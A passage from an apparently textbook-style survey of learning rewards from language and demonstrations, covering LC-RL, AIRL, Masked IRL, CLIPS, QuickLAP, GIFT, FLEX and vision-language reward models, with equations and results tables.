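Counting the demonstrator's visits is easy, but ρ_model changes with every update, and IRL takes so much computation because ρ_model must be recomputed by reinforcement learning each time. Fu and colleagues avoided this by training only in houses with a known map. They divided each floor into tiles, so that a state consists of the agent's tile, the direction it faces and, if there is something to carry, where that object is. The result of every action is known in advance, so an algorithm called *Q-iteration* can find the optimal policy without trial and error. It computes the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it, and repeats this until the values settle. A second calculation puts all the probability on the starting state and moves it forward one step at a time according to that policy. Adding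 up the probability that passes through each state gives ρ_model.

The map therefore determines which rewards to raise and which to lower, but the reward network receives only the images, the action and the command, so after training it can score images from a house that nobody has mapped. An agent in that house can learn from the scores by ordinary reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a laboratory and using it elsewhere.

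### The houses and the commands

The experiments used 14 objects and 76 house layouts from SUNCG, a collection of 3D models of homes. Of the 1,413 tasks, 697 required the agent to reach a place or object ("go to X") and 716 required it to carry something ("move X to Y"). A template generated all the commands. Fu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in new houses.

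Each training task came with ten demonstrations. A program produced them by solving the task with the true reward and the map, so they had none of the hesitations of a human demonstrator. LC-RL itself never received the true reward.

The images also made the problem easier. At each position the agent got four views of 32 by 24 pixels, one in each compass direction. Each pixel carried a label for one of 61 classes of object instead of a colour. The network had to connect the words "fruit bowl" with the right label and learn how close the agent must get, but it didn't have to recognise a fruit bowl from its appearance.

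The network suited this job because it kept only the strongest response of each image filter, wherever in the view it occurred, so a bowl on the left counted the same as a bowl on the right. When Fu and colleagues replaced this step with a general-purpose layer, success on new tasks fell from 49.7% to 38.4%.

### Do rewards transfer better than policies?

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning as a more generalisable alternative to behavioural cloning. Fu and colleagues tested this idea by running Q-iteration on the learned rewards, including in new houses, and counting how often the resulting behaviour completed the task.

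| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression on the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| GAIL with an exact planner | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Behavioural cloning | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |

The first row comes from a network that learned to predict the true reward directly, so it shows roughly the best LC-RL could achieve. Cloning also had favorable training data, the exact probabilities of the optimal actions instead of ten sampled demonstrations. It still did much worse than LC-RL and never completed a carrying task in new houses. AGILE kept most of its success in new houses, but its success rate was already low. It had to train its policy by trial and error and never completed a carrying task in any house.

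LC-RL and GAIL performed equally well on the training tasks, but LC-RL did better in new houses, which is consistent with Fu and colleagues' warning about reusing GAIL's discriminator. The true gap may be smaller than the eight points in the table, because the published totals for new houses don't all weight the two kinds of task the same way. With equal weights, the gap is closer to six points.

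The ordering supports the hypothesis that the "what" transfers better than the "how", but part of LC-RL's lead over cloning comes from its planner having a complete map of each new house. The planner also had the learned reward for every position in the house. The cloned policy had only the agent's current view, the direction it faced and whether it was holding something. If the cup is three rooms away in an unfamiliar house, those inputs don't indicate which door to take.

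Learning a reward from demonstrations can work better than learning a policy from them directly, even though passing the demonstrations through a reward model can't add information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examined why this happens in the fine-tuning of language models. They found most support for an explanation that applies when checking an answer is simpler than producing one. A simple checker, such as a fruit-bowl detector, is easier to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that are optimal for simple checkers. The benefit depends on the search succeeding, which Q-iteration guarantees.

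### Taking away the planner

Fu and colleagues also trained agents on the learned rewards with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. The agent usually takes the action it currently rates best and sometimes takes a random one. DQN doesn't need a map, so this setup is closer to how someone would use LC-RL in an unmapped house.

When ordinary reinforcement learning replaced the exact planner, success with LC-RL's reward fell to about 8% on all three sets of tasks. That is no better than the cloned policy's 8.5% in new houses and far below its 40.3% on the training tasks, so the learned reward's large advantage over cloning disappeared.

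The network trained on the true reward fell just as far, to between 7% and 9%, so most of this drop isn't specific to LC-RL. An agent that moves at random almost never finds the cup and carries it to the bed within the 30-step limit, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

To separate this problem from the quality of the reward, Fu and colleagues added a bonus for moves that brought the agent closer to completing the task. They based it on a result in reward theory that such a bonus can speed up learning without changing the best policy. Computing the bonus requires the map, so it is a diagnostic rather than a remedy. These are the results in new houses:

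| Reward | Exact planner | DQN | DQN with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression on the true reward | 65.7% | 9.2% | 57.5% |
| LC-RL | 36.4% | 8.0% | 14.9% |

With the bonus, agents trained on the regression reward recovered most of their success, but those trained on LC-RL's reward recovered little. Poor exploration therefore explains the low scores without the bonus, but LC-RL's reward has a further problem.

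Fu and colleagues suggest that the problem is noise in the learned rewards. Plots of these rewards show small bumps in places unrelated to the command. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and a patch of corridor mistakenly gives 0.1 per step. Over 30 steps, the patch's rewards add up to at most 3, so a planner goes to the goal. But an agent that has found the corridor and never reached the goal learns to stay in the corridor.

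Training does little to remove these bumps, because an update changes the reward only where the demonstrator's visits differ from those of an optimal agent. If neither goes into the corridor, the difference is zero and the bump stays. A reward can reproduce the demonstrations very well and still be a poor guide for an agent that has just started learning, which spends most of its time in the places where training didn't correct the reward. Regression on the true reward avoids this problem because it corrects the network's predictions directly.

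### Arriving without putting the object down

LC-RL's reward also had a systematic error on carrying tasks. It often rewarded the agent for reaching the destination with the object still in its hands. An exact planner will exploit this false positive, because an agent that is already rewarded for standing next to the bed with the cup has no need to put the cup down.

The update rule may explain this error. In every demonstration of "move the cup to the bed", the agent is at some point next to the bed and still holding the cup. The rule raises the reward for states the demonstrator visits, including this one. The demonstrations also show the agent putting the cup down, but this comes only one step after it arrives, so the reward for arriving looks much like the reward for finishing. Regression on the true reward succeeded on 87.0% of carrying tasks in training, compared with 63.8% for LC-RL,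 so a network with this design can learn the difference when it has better labels.

Fu and colleagues cite lower success on carrying tasks as a sign of this error, but the results are mixed. LC-RL did worse on carrying than on navigation in training and in new houses, though it did better on carrying for new tasks in familiar houses (56.7% against 47.8%). Some of the remaining failures come from ambiguous commands. If a house has two beds, the agent can't ask which one "the bed" refers to.

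### Learning the reward without a map

An exact planner requires a world small enough to list every state. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) removes this requirement. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, before Justin Fu led the work on LC-RL. It trains a policy and a discriminator in turn, as GAIL does, but the discriminator has a fixed form:

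D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned function. When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D is 0.5 only when exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f is now the log of the expert's action probabilities and still distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

This f isn't yet a portable reward, because it rates actions by what works in the training environment. AIRL therefore splits it into parts:

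f = g + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The h terms are meant to absorb how promising each position is in this particular environment, which leaves g as the reward to keep. Fu, Luo and Levine showed that, under certain conditions, g recovers the true reward up to a constant if it depends only on the state. If g can also depend on the action, it may simply reward the expert's old moves.

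They tested this by freezing the reward, changing the world and training a new policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. In one test, they shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Under the new policy, the ant turned around and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned for the healthy ant scored −58.8. In a maze with a moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. When the reward also depended on actions, the agent followed the old path, which was now blocked.

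This is more direct evidence that rewards transfer than LC-RL provides, since the new policies had no planner. However, each reward covered only one task and did not involve language. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves that a reward learned under one set of physical rules has no general guarantee of working under another. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) derive a guarantee of transfer when the demonstrations come from at least two sufficiently different environments, which supports LC-RL's use of many houses.

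### Human instructions in real buildings

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) combined AIRL with language, using human instructions and photographs instead of templates and labelled pixels. It used Room-to-Room, a dataset of 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings, including homes, offices and churches. Crowd workers wrote three instructions for each route, averaging 29 words each. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints, each with a panoramic photograph, and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the end of the route.

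Fu and colleagues left out instructions like these, which describe the route as well as the destination. One begins "Head indoors and take the hallway to the living room". The reward network therefore takes as input a summary of everything the agent has seen along the route, produced by a network that Zhou and Small had already trained by cloning. Its g also depends on the action, so it lacks the protection that a state-only reward offers.

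Zhou and Small's main addition is a *goal generator*, a network that reads a route and writes an instruction for it. It includes a random component, so it can describe the same route in different ways. Suppose the agent is told to go to the kitchen but ends up in the bathroom. The route fails the original instruction, but the generator can write one that the route satisfies, such as "walk down the hallway and stop by the sink". Zhou and Small used the generator to write two more instructions for each demonstration, to turn the agent's own routes into positive examples for the reward model, and to give the policy more instructions to practise.

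The table shows success rates after a million steps of practice, averaged over eight runs:

| Method | New instructions, familiar buildings | New buildings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| LC-RL, retrained by sampling | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| AGILE | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| Zhou and Small, without the generator | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| Zhou and Small, full method | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| Full method, after further training in the new buildings | – | 49.1% |

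LC-RL did worse than cloning here, which matches its results with DQN. However, Zhou and Small had to modify LC-RL heavily, replacing its exact planner, which couldn't handle these buildings, with AIRL and a sampling-based learning algorithm. Their own method without the generator adds a mechanism that lets the network focus on the relevant words. This was enough to match cloning, but its lead of less than one point is within the variation between runs. The clear improvement came from adding the generated instructions.

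Generated instructions could also distort the reward. When Zhou and Small used them only as positive examples for the agent's own routes, success in familiar buildings fell from 44.9% to 42.7%, because the discriminator had learned to recognise the generator's instructions and gave them high rewards whatever the agent did. Also training the policy on relabelled routes reduced success to 10.1%. Adding the generated instructions to the demonstrations raised it to 50.4%. The policy then practised these instructions and sometimes failed, so they also appeared among the negative examples and their style no longer marked an example as positive.

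The 35.7% figure measures how well the finished policy transfers, not how well the reward does, because Zhou and Small tested the policy in the new buildings without training it further. The policy learned through a reward did better than the cloned policy, but both succeeded about 67% as often in the new buildings as in familiar ones.

For the last row of the table, Zhou and Small did allow practice in the new buildings, but without any human instructions or demonstrations from there. They used cloning to train a policy that follows plausible routes without an instruction, collected 15,000 of its routes in the new buildings, and used the generator to describe them. Another million steps of training with these as new demonstrations raised success from 35.7% to 49.1%. When the 15,000 routes came from random exploration instead, the extra training didn't raise success, which was 34.7%.

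The reward may not explain this gain, because both the reward model and the policy continued to train on the new demonstrations. Behavioural cloning could have learned from the same generated pairs, but Zhou and Small don't report that comparison. They cite a 2019 system by Tan, Yu and Bansal that also trained on machine-written instructions and reached 64.5% in new buildings. That system had advantages that Zhou and Small ruled out for their own method, including access to the correct action at every position during training. Success rates on Room-to-Room have risen since. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports 81% in familiar buildings and 77% in new ones, and *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reports 78% in new ones.

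## Masked IRL: an instruction and a demonstration that clarify each other

LC-RL's commands always named the object or place that mattered, but people are often less explicit. *Masked IRL*, by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues at MIT, gives the example of a robot arm handing someone a coffee mug. The person guides the arm along a curved path that passes close to them but far from a laptop, and says "Stay away".

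The path alone fits several preferences. The person may want the mug close to them, away from the laptop, or both, or they may just like curved paths. The instruction "stay away" doesn't specify whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person. Together, the path and the instruction make the laptop the most likely thing to avoid, because "stay away" is an odd way to ask for the mug to come closer, and the person is unlikely to want it kept away from them when they moved it right past themselves.

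Masked IRL uses a language model to complete such an instruction and then mark which parts of the robot's state matter for it. An extra term in the training loss discourages the reward from depending on the other parts.

### Completing the instruction

Masked IRL interprets a demonstrated path by comparing it with the shortest path between the same start and end points, which represents what the arm would have done if nobody had a preference. The language model, GPT-5, receives the instruction, both paths and a description of the scene. Each path is a table with 19 numbers for each of 21 moments. The model's task is to write complete commands that would explain the difference between the paths. For example, if the demonstration stays further from the laptop than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop".

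The same words can therefore mean different things when paired with different demonstrations. If the path avoids two objects, the model can return two commands, and both become training examples.

The researchers wrote some of the common sense into the prompt. They explain that distance from the table is mainly vertical, whereas distance from a flat laptop is mainly horizontal. So if the arm carries the mug high above the table and directly over the laptop, "Stay away" should refer to the table. The prompt also includes worked examples for an instruction that omits the object and for one that contains only an object's name.

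### Penalising irrelevant information

A second language model, GPT-4o, reads the completed instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Three of the numbers give the position of the robot's gripper, nine its rotation, three the person's position, three the laptop's position and one the table's height. For "Stay away from the laptop", the six numbers for the positions of the gripper and the laptop should be marked 1 and the other 13 marked 0. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) had already used GPT-4 similarly, to mark which of eight features mattered in people's descriptions of the flights they wanted.

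The reward network takes in the state and the instruction, and the instruction can rescale each number in the state. The network could learn by itself to multiply the person's position by zero when the instruction concerns the laptop. But, like LC-RL in its houses, it can only learn this if the demonstrations show the person standing in enough different places.

The *masking loss* creates this variety artificially. It changes one irrelevant number at random and penalises the network if the reward changes:

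L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾, ℓ) − r(s, ℓ)|

Here s runs over the states in a demonstration, ℓ is the instruction, and mⱼ is the mark for component j. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same as s except for a random amount between 0 and 1 added to component j. Relevant components have mⱼ = 1, so they add nothing to the sum. Training minimises

L_IRL + λ · L_mask

where L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss, which is small when the demonstrations are probable under the reward. The weight λ was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot. In the fruit bowl example, the masking loss would in effect move the worktop around within the first house and require the reward to stay the same.

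A simpler option is to set the irrelevant components to zero before the network receives them. This works well if the marks are correct, but a wrong mark does more damage than it would with the masking loss. To see why, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the components, r = Σ wⱼsⱼ. Adding a random ε to component j changes the reward by wⱼε. Since ε averages 0.5, the masking loss adds λ|wⱼ|/2 to the total loss for each state, so it penalizes the size of the weight.

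Suppose the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, but the demonstrations consistently steer around the laptop. Giving the position some weight makes the demonstrations more probable, and training will add that weight if the gain exceeds the penalty. Deleting the position is like setting an infinite penalty, so no number of demonstrations can correct the mistake. The same trade-off applies to the real reward network, although it is not a weighted sum.

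The opposite mistake, marking an irrelevant component as relevant, matters less under either approach. The component simply receives no special treatment, as in LC-RL.

### Tests with simulated preferences

Hwang and colleagues simulated people who care about up to five features of a path: its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Each feature has a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one where every weight is 0. They trained the reward model on 40 of these preferences and then, more briefly, on 30 new ones. They tested it on pairs of paths with the objects in new positions, counting how often it scored the path with the higher true reward above the other.

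LC-RL, here the same network trained without the masking loss, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to perform equally well. With perfect marks, deletion also beat LC-RL. With the language model's marks, deletion performed poorly, especially with many demonstrations, while the masking loss kept its advantage. This is what one would expect if deletion discards information that the demonstrations could otherwise supply.

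The test of ambiguous instructions was simpler, with only six preferences: staying close to, or away from, the table, the laptop or the person. The instructions left out either the object, as in "Stay close", or the relation, as in "Table". On average, the language model completed 76.4% of them correctly. A random guess would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half the time when the relation is missing, or about 42% overall. Returning two commands improved the odds, because an answer counted as correct if either matched, but the model averaged only 1.12 commands per answer.

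Better instructions also led to better marks:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Precision is the share of components marked relevant that were relevant. Recall is the share of relevant components that were marked, and F1 combines the two. Clarification raised precision a good deal but slightly lowered recall. A likely reason is that a model given only "Stay away" can mark every object, including the right one. If it first completes the instruction with the wrong object, it will probably leave the right one out. Clarification therefore removes many harmless errors but adds a few harmful ones, so it matters more that the training loss can tolerate a missing component.

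On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than LC-RL with ambiguous ones. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run, and picking that run requires knowing the right answers. The prompt's worked examples also cover the same two kinds of omission as the test.

Clarification also depends on having a demonstration. If someone later says "Stay away" in a new kitchen without guiding the arm, there is no path to compare with the shortest one. The trained reward model can still score paths against those words, but the words are still ambiguous. In the tests, the models trained on clarified instructions also received clarified instructions.

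### Tests on a real arm

For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, two for each of 50 preferences in each of 12 object arrangements. The learned reward was then used to pick the highest-scoring path from a recorded set, for preferences not seen in training. Regret was the difference in true reward between that path and the best path in the set. With the language model's marks, Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's. With perfect marks it was 59.4% lower, so errors in the language model's marks increased regret.

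The learned rewards also changed less when the team added noise to irrelevant components. This result is weaker evidence than the regret, because the masking loss directly penalizes such changes.

Choosing among recorded paths is easier than training a policy by trial and error, because a fixed set of paths offers far fewer opportunities to exploit errors in the reward. The experiment is good evidence that Masked IRL ranks reasonable paths better than LC-RL does, but it doesn't test whether an agent could safely train on the reward.

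The researchers assigned the experts the preferences to demonstrate, so the true reward was again a combination of the five chosen features. The researchers also chose the 19 numbers by hand, and no mark can make the reward depend on something those numbers omit. If the person cares about a power cable on the table or how full the mug is, the reward model has no input that could represent it.

### Speakers who choose their words

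Masked IRL uses a language model to infer why someone said what they said. Another approach is to model the probability that a speaker with certain preferences would choose particular words, then use Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the words.

Suppose a customer tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive. From the choice alone, the customer might like JetBlue or might like expensive flights. But they said "JetBlue" and not "expensive". Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, treat this choice of words as evidence. In their model, the probability that someone with preferences θ says u when faced with options M is

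p(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The first term covers words that the speaker chooses to get the right flight booked now. The second covers words that describe the speaker's general preferences, which will help with later bookings. The parameter α sets the balance between the two terms.

For example, suppose the customer is equally likely to be a JetBlue fan or someone who prefers expensive flights. Either would choose this flight, and either could identify it equally well by its airline or its price, so let p_action be 0.5 for both. When describing their preferences, the JetBlue fan would mention JetBlue 90% of the time and the other customer 10%. With α at 0.5, the probability of the utterance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 for the fan and 0.3 for the other customer, so the agent should now be 70% confident that the customer is a JetBlue fan. With α at 1,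 the words would only identify a flight, and the probability would stay at 50%. Lin and colleagues regard LC-RL as an example of α = 1, because it infers rewards only from the behaviour that the words refer to.

The dataset contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games between pairs of crowd workers, and 91 of the games were set aside for testing the model. One player had hidden preferences over eight features of a flight and described the best of three options to the other, who could try to book later flights without further help. The model read one player's utterances and then chose a flight from each of 1,000 new random sets of three. It picked the best flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% with only the action term and 57.8% with only the reward term. Knowing three of the eight preference weights exactly would give 60.2%.

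Most of the improvement over the action-only model therefore came from treating the words as a description of preferences, and combining the two terms added 1.3 points. Words helped most early on, because people mention their strongest preferences first. Flight choices became more useful later, since every choice also gives information about features that nobody mentions. The 91 test games were those where players communicated most successfully, so accuracy may be lower for less articulate speakers.

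Actions can also clarify a request while someone is still carrying out their plan. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a person and an assistant share a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. The person walks some way and says "Can you pass me the red key?", but there are several red keys. The assistant, CLIPS, assumes that the person wants one of four gems, has a plan for the two of them to reach it, and has just mentioned part of that plan.

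For each gem, CLIPS computes a plan and multiplies the probability of the person's steps under that plan by the probability of the request. This gives a probability for each gem, and CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. A language model supplies only the probability that someone would word a particular command this way. The calculation excludes the assistant's own actions as evidence, because an assistant that had been standing still might otherwise conclude that the person's plan didn't require help.

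The table gives averages over 30 problems. Precision here is the share of the keys and doors each method selected that were the right ones for helping the person.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |

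Inferring the goal from the actions alone was barely better than guessing among four gems, but combining the actions with the instruction was much more accurate than using the instruction alone. CLIPS's judgements about goals correlated at 0.93 with the average judgements of the human participants. In one problem, the person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetched both.

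CLIPS does this in a small world, where it checks every goal on a complete list of possible goals. It infers what someone wants on one occasion, whereas Masked IRL learns a reward that can score new scenes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that CLIPS can't ask a question when it is unsure.

GPT-4V's poor result no longer reflects what language models can do without an explicit model of the speaker. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested later models on 20 scenarios in the same kind of world. With seven worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants. This makes it more plausible that a language model can do the reasoning Masked IRL requires, at least in settings a prompt can describe fully.

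### Less careful speakers

Generated instructions can make language look more reliable than it is. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), learns from physical corrections, such as a turn of the steering wheel, together with what the person says at the time. A language model estimates which features the words concern, how much each feature's weight should change, and how confident it is. The update for each weight is

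new weight = old weight + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

where ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature, μ is the change suggested by the words, and σ² is the uncertainty about the words. Λ is large for features that the words don't concern, which keeps their weights close to the old values. When the words are clear, σ² is near zero and the update is approximately μ. When they are vague, σ² is large and the update is approximately ΔΦ/Λ, so the physical correction decides.

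In a simulated arm task, this combination had an error of 0.044, no better than the 0.043 from using μ alone. Corrections alone gave an error of 0.102, and using the words only to mark the relevant features barely reduced it, to 0.100. In a driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, marking the features roughly halved the error, but the full method reduced it much further. The words can therefore provide more information than which features matter.

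The results changed when 15 non-expert users drove the simulated car, and the combined method had a significantly lower error than words or corrections alone. People said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature of the reward, and one participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. *Masked IRL* drew its ambiguous instructions from two simple patterns and paired them with demonstrations that matched them, so its 76.4% would probably be lower with users like these.

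All these methods work best when people leave out only what the context supplies. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested language models with a speaker who leaves out more than that. The models built block structures from instructions that sometimes omitted a colour or a number. Copying the missing detail from the previous structure was always correct for one simulated speaker, but it was wrong for eight of the other speaker's 12 incomplete instructions.

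Models gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. A wrong structure therefore scored 20 points less than a correct one, so a question is worth asking when the chance of error is above 25%. Once a model has learned how the two speakers behave, it should ask the unreliable speaker about every incomplete instruction and the reliable one about none. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the unreliable speaker 12 questions and the reliable one 11.75, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked 9.5 and 8.5. GPT-5.1 asked almost none. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported lower confidence with the unreliable speaker, so they had detected the difference but did not use it to decide when to ask.

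Masked IRL has no step for asking clarifying questions. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) observes that this line of work, including CLIPS, resolves ambiguity using only the words and actions the agent already has.

### Objects that nobody demonstrated

Even a correct clarification can be too narrow. Someone who keeps coffee away from a laptop probably wants it kept away from anything that water would damage, but a reward for avoiding laptops won't protect a phone. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem. Like Masked IRL, it has a language model compare demonstrations with reference paths, but the model describes the broader intention. In a new scene, the language model matches each object to a training object that plays the same role under that intention, or marks it as irrelevant. The original reward function then scores the phone as if it were the laptop.

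Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. It identified the preferred path more often than the next best method, by 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. Methods that matched objects by appearance or name made mistakes such as treating a toothbrush like a paintbrush when the aim was to pack art supplies. The reward function never changed, so the generalisation to new objects came from the language model. That generalisation depends on how broadly the language model describes the intention, and Amin and colleagues found that this breadth can vary unpredictably.

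Another successor lets people correct the robot's list of relevant features as they go. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which can add a missing feature or broaden an existing one as well as mask an irrelevant one. The experiments scored the robot's behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. A method that could only mask features from a long list scored 1.00 when irrelevant features were the only problem, but 0.43 when the correction also called for a new feature. FLEX scored at least 0.91 in all seven scenarios. In a user study, 12 participants typed corrections to steer the robot towards a preference that the researchers had set, and they rated FLEX better than the masking method at understanding their intent.

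FLEX still relies on a language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Masked IRL has the same weakness. Suppose someone wants the mug kept away from the laptop only while they are sitting at it. Their position matters, but a language model given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop" would mark it as irrelevant. The demonstrations could still reveal the preference if λ is small enough for them to override the mark.

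## Rewards from pretrained models, and demonstrations that correct them

AGILE and LC-RL learned rewards for instructions only from the examples their designers supplied. Neither could score the instruction "sit in the lotus position", because nothing in their training connected those words with a picture. Images and text from the internet probably include the lotus position many times, so researchers have tried using models pretrained on such data as rewards for instructions without supplied examples. They compare an image of the situation with the instruction, ask a model whether the task is done, or have a language model write the reward as a program.

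### Comparing images with instructions

CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, consists of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the other converts a text into an embedding of the same length. Training on captioned pictures makes the embeddings of matching pairs point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

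R(s) = (g · s) / (|g| |s|)

Here g is the embedding of the instruction, and s is the embedding of an image of the current state. To compute g · s, one multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds up the results. The lengths of the embeddings are |g| and |s|. The reward is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only three, roughly representing standing, kneeling and an unusual background. Let the text "a humanoid robot kneeling" have the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). All embeddings in this example have length 1, so the reward is just g · s.

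| Image | Embedding | Cosine reward | Corrected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot standing almost upright | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.58 + 0.22 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Robot kneeling, unusual background | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.29 + 0.51 = 0.80 | 1.00 |

The cosine reward is the same for both images, although only one shows a kneeling robot. Rocamonde and colleagues' correction uses a second text that describes the neutral situation, such as "a humanoid robot". Let its embedding b be (1, 0, 0). The line from b to g then represents the change from any robot to a kneeling one. If p is the point on this line closest to s, the corrected reward is

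R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²

This equals the cosine when α is 0. The last column of the table uses α = 1, where only the position along the line matters, so the background has no effect. Intermediate values of α mostly worked better than either extreme, since the line may also miss something relevant.

The main experiment used the plain cosine to train a simulated humanoid in eight postures, each described in one sentence. A human rater counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the posture for at least half of it. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits had a 100% success rate. Hands on hips reached 64%, while crossed arms and standing on one leg never succeeded. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP couldn't distinguish the two arm positions from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make it impossible to balance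 on one leg.

The robot needed realistic images to kneel reliably. With the simulator's original graphics, it succeeded only 36% of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The size of the model mattered even more. The robot learned to kneel with the largest of four CLIP models but never succeeded with the other three. The rewards' agreement with human labels improved gradually with model size, so a modest improvement in a reward can decide whether training works.

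A related method, RoboCLIP, uses a demonstration video instead of a sentence and compares its embedding with that of the robot's video. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that its scores for successful videos of the same task could differ by a factor of up to a thousand. Even after they rescaled the scores, policies trained on them didn't succeed on any of four simulated tasks. RoboCLIP uses an older video model, so newer embeddings might do better. But a nut held just above a peg looks much like a nut on the peg, so with any similarity score, someone still has to decide what score counts as finishing the task.

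### Asking whether the task is done

A *vision-language model* that can answer questions offers a more direct test. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) gave the Flamingo model short video clips with questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

Flamingo's answers were close to chance in a simulated house, so the team fine-tuned it on human judgements of 546,887 recorded attempts. They compared it with a specialised detector trained on the same kind of data. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, for which guessing gives 50%:

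| Test in the simulated house | Specialised detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New attempts at training tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents on training tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents on new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Pretraining made a clear difference only on new tasks, which included verbs such as "hit" that never occurred in training. Even there, Flamingo was only nine points better than guessing.

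It helped more with unfamiliar views. In a test with a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, moving the camera reduced the specialised detector's accuracy on inserting the medium gear from 98.4% to 53.1%, but reduced Flamingo's only from 94.4% to 89.8%. Adding irrelevant objects to the scene also did little harm to Flamingo's accuracy. The specialised detector was still more accurate under the original conditions.

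Du and colleagues expect these models to transfer more easily than policies, for the same "what" versus "how" reason that motivated AGILE and LC-RL. But they used the detector only to select successful demonstrations for behavioural cloning. In one comparison, policies for inserting the large gear succeeded 30% of the time when Flamingo selected the demonstrations and 33% when the specialised detector did. No agent learned by trial and error using the detector's judgments as reward, so the experiment doesn't show how badly an agent could exploit the detector's mistakes.

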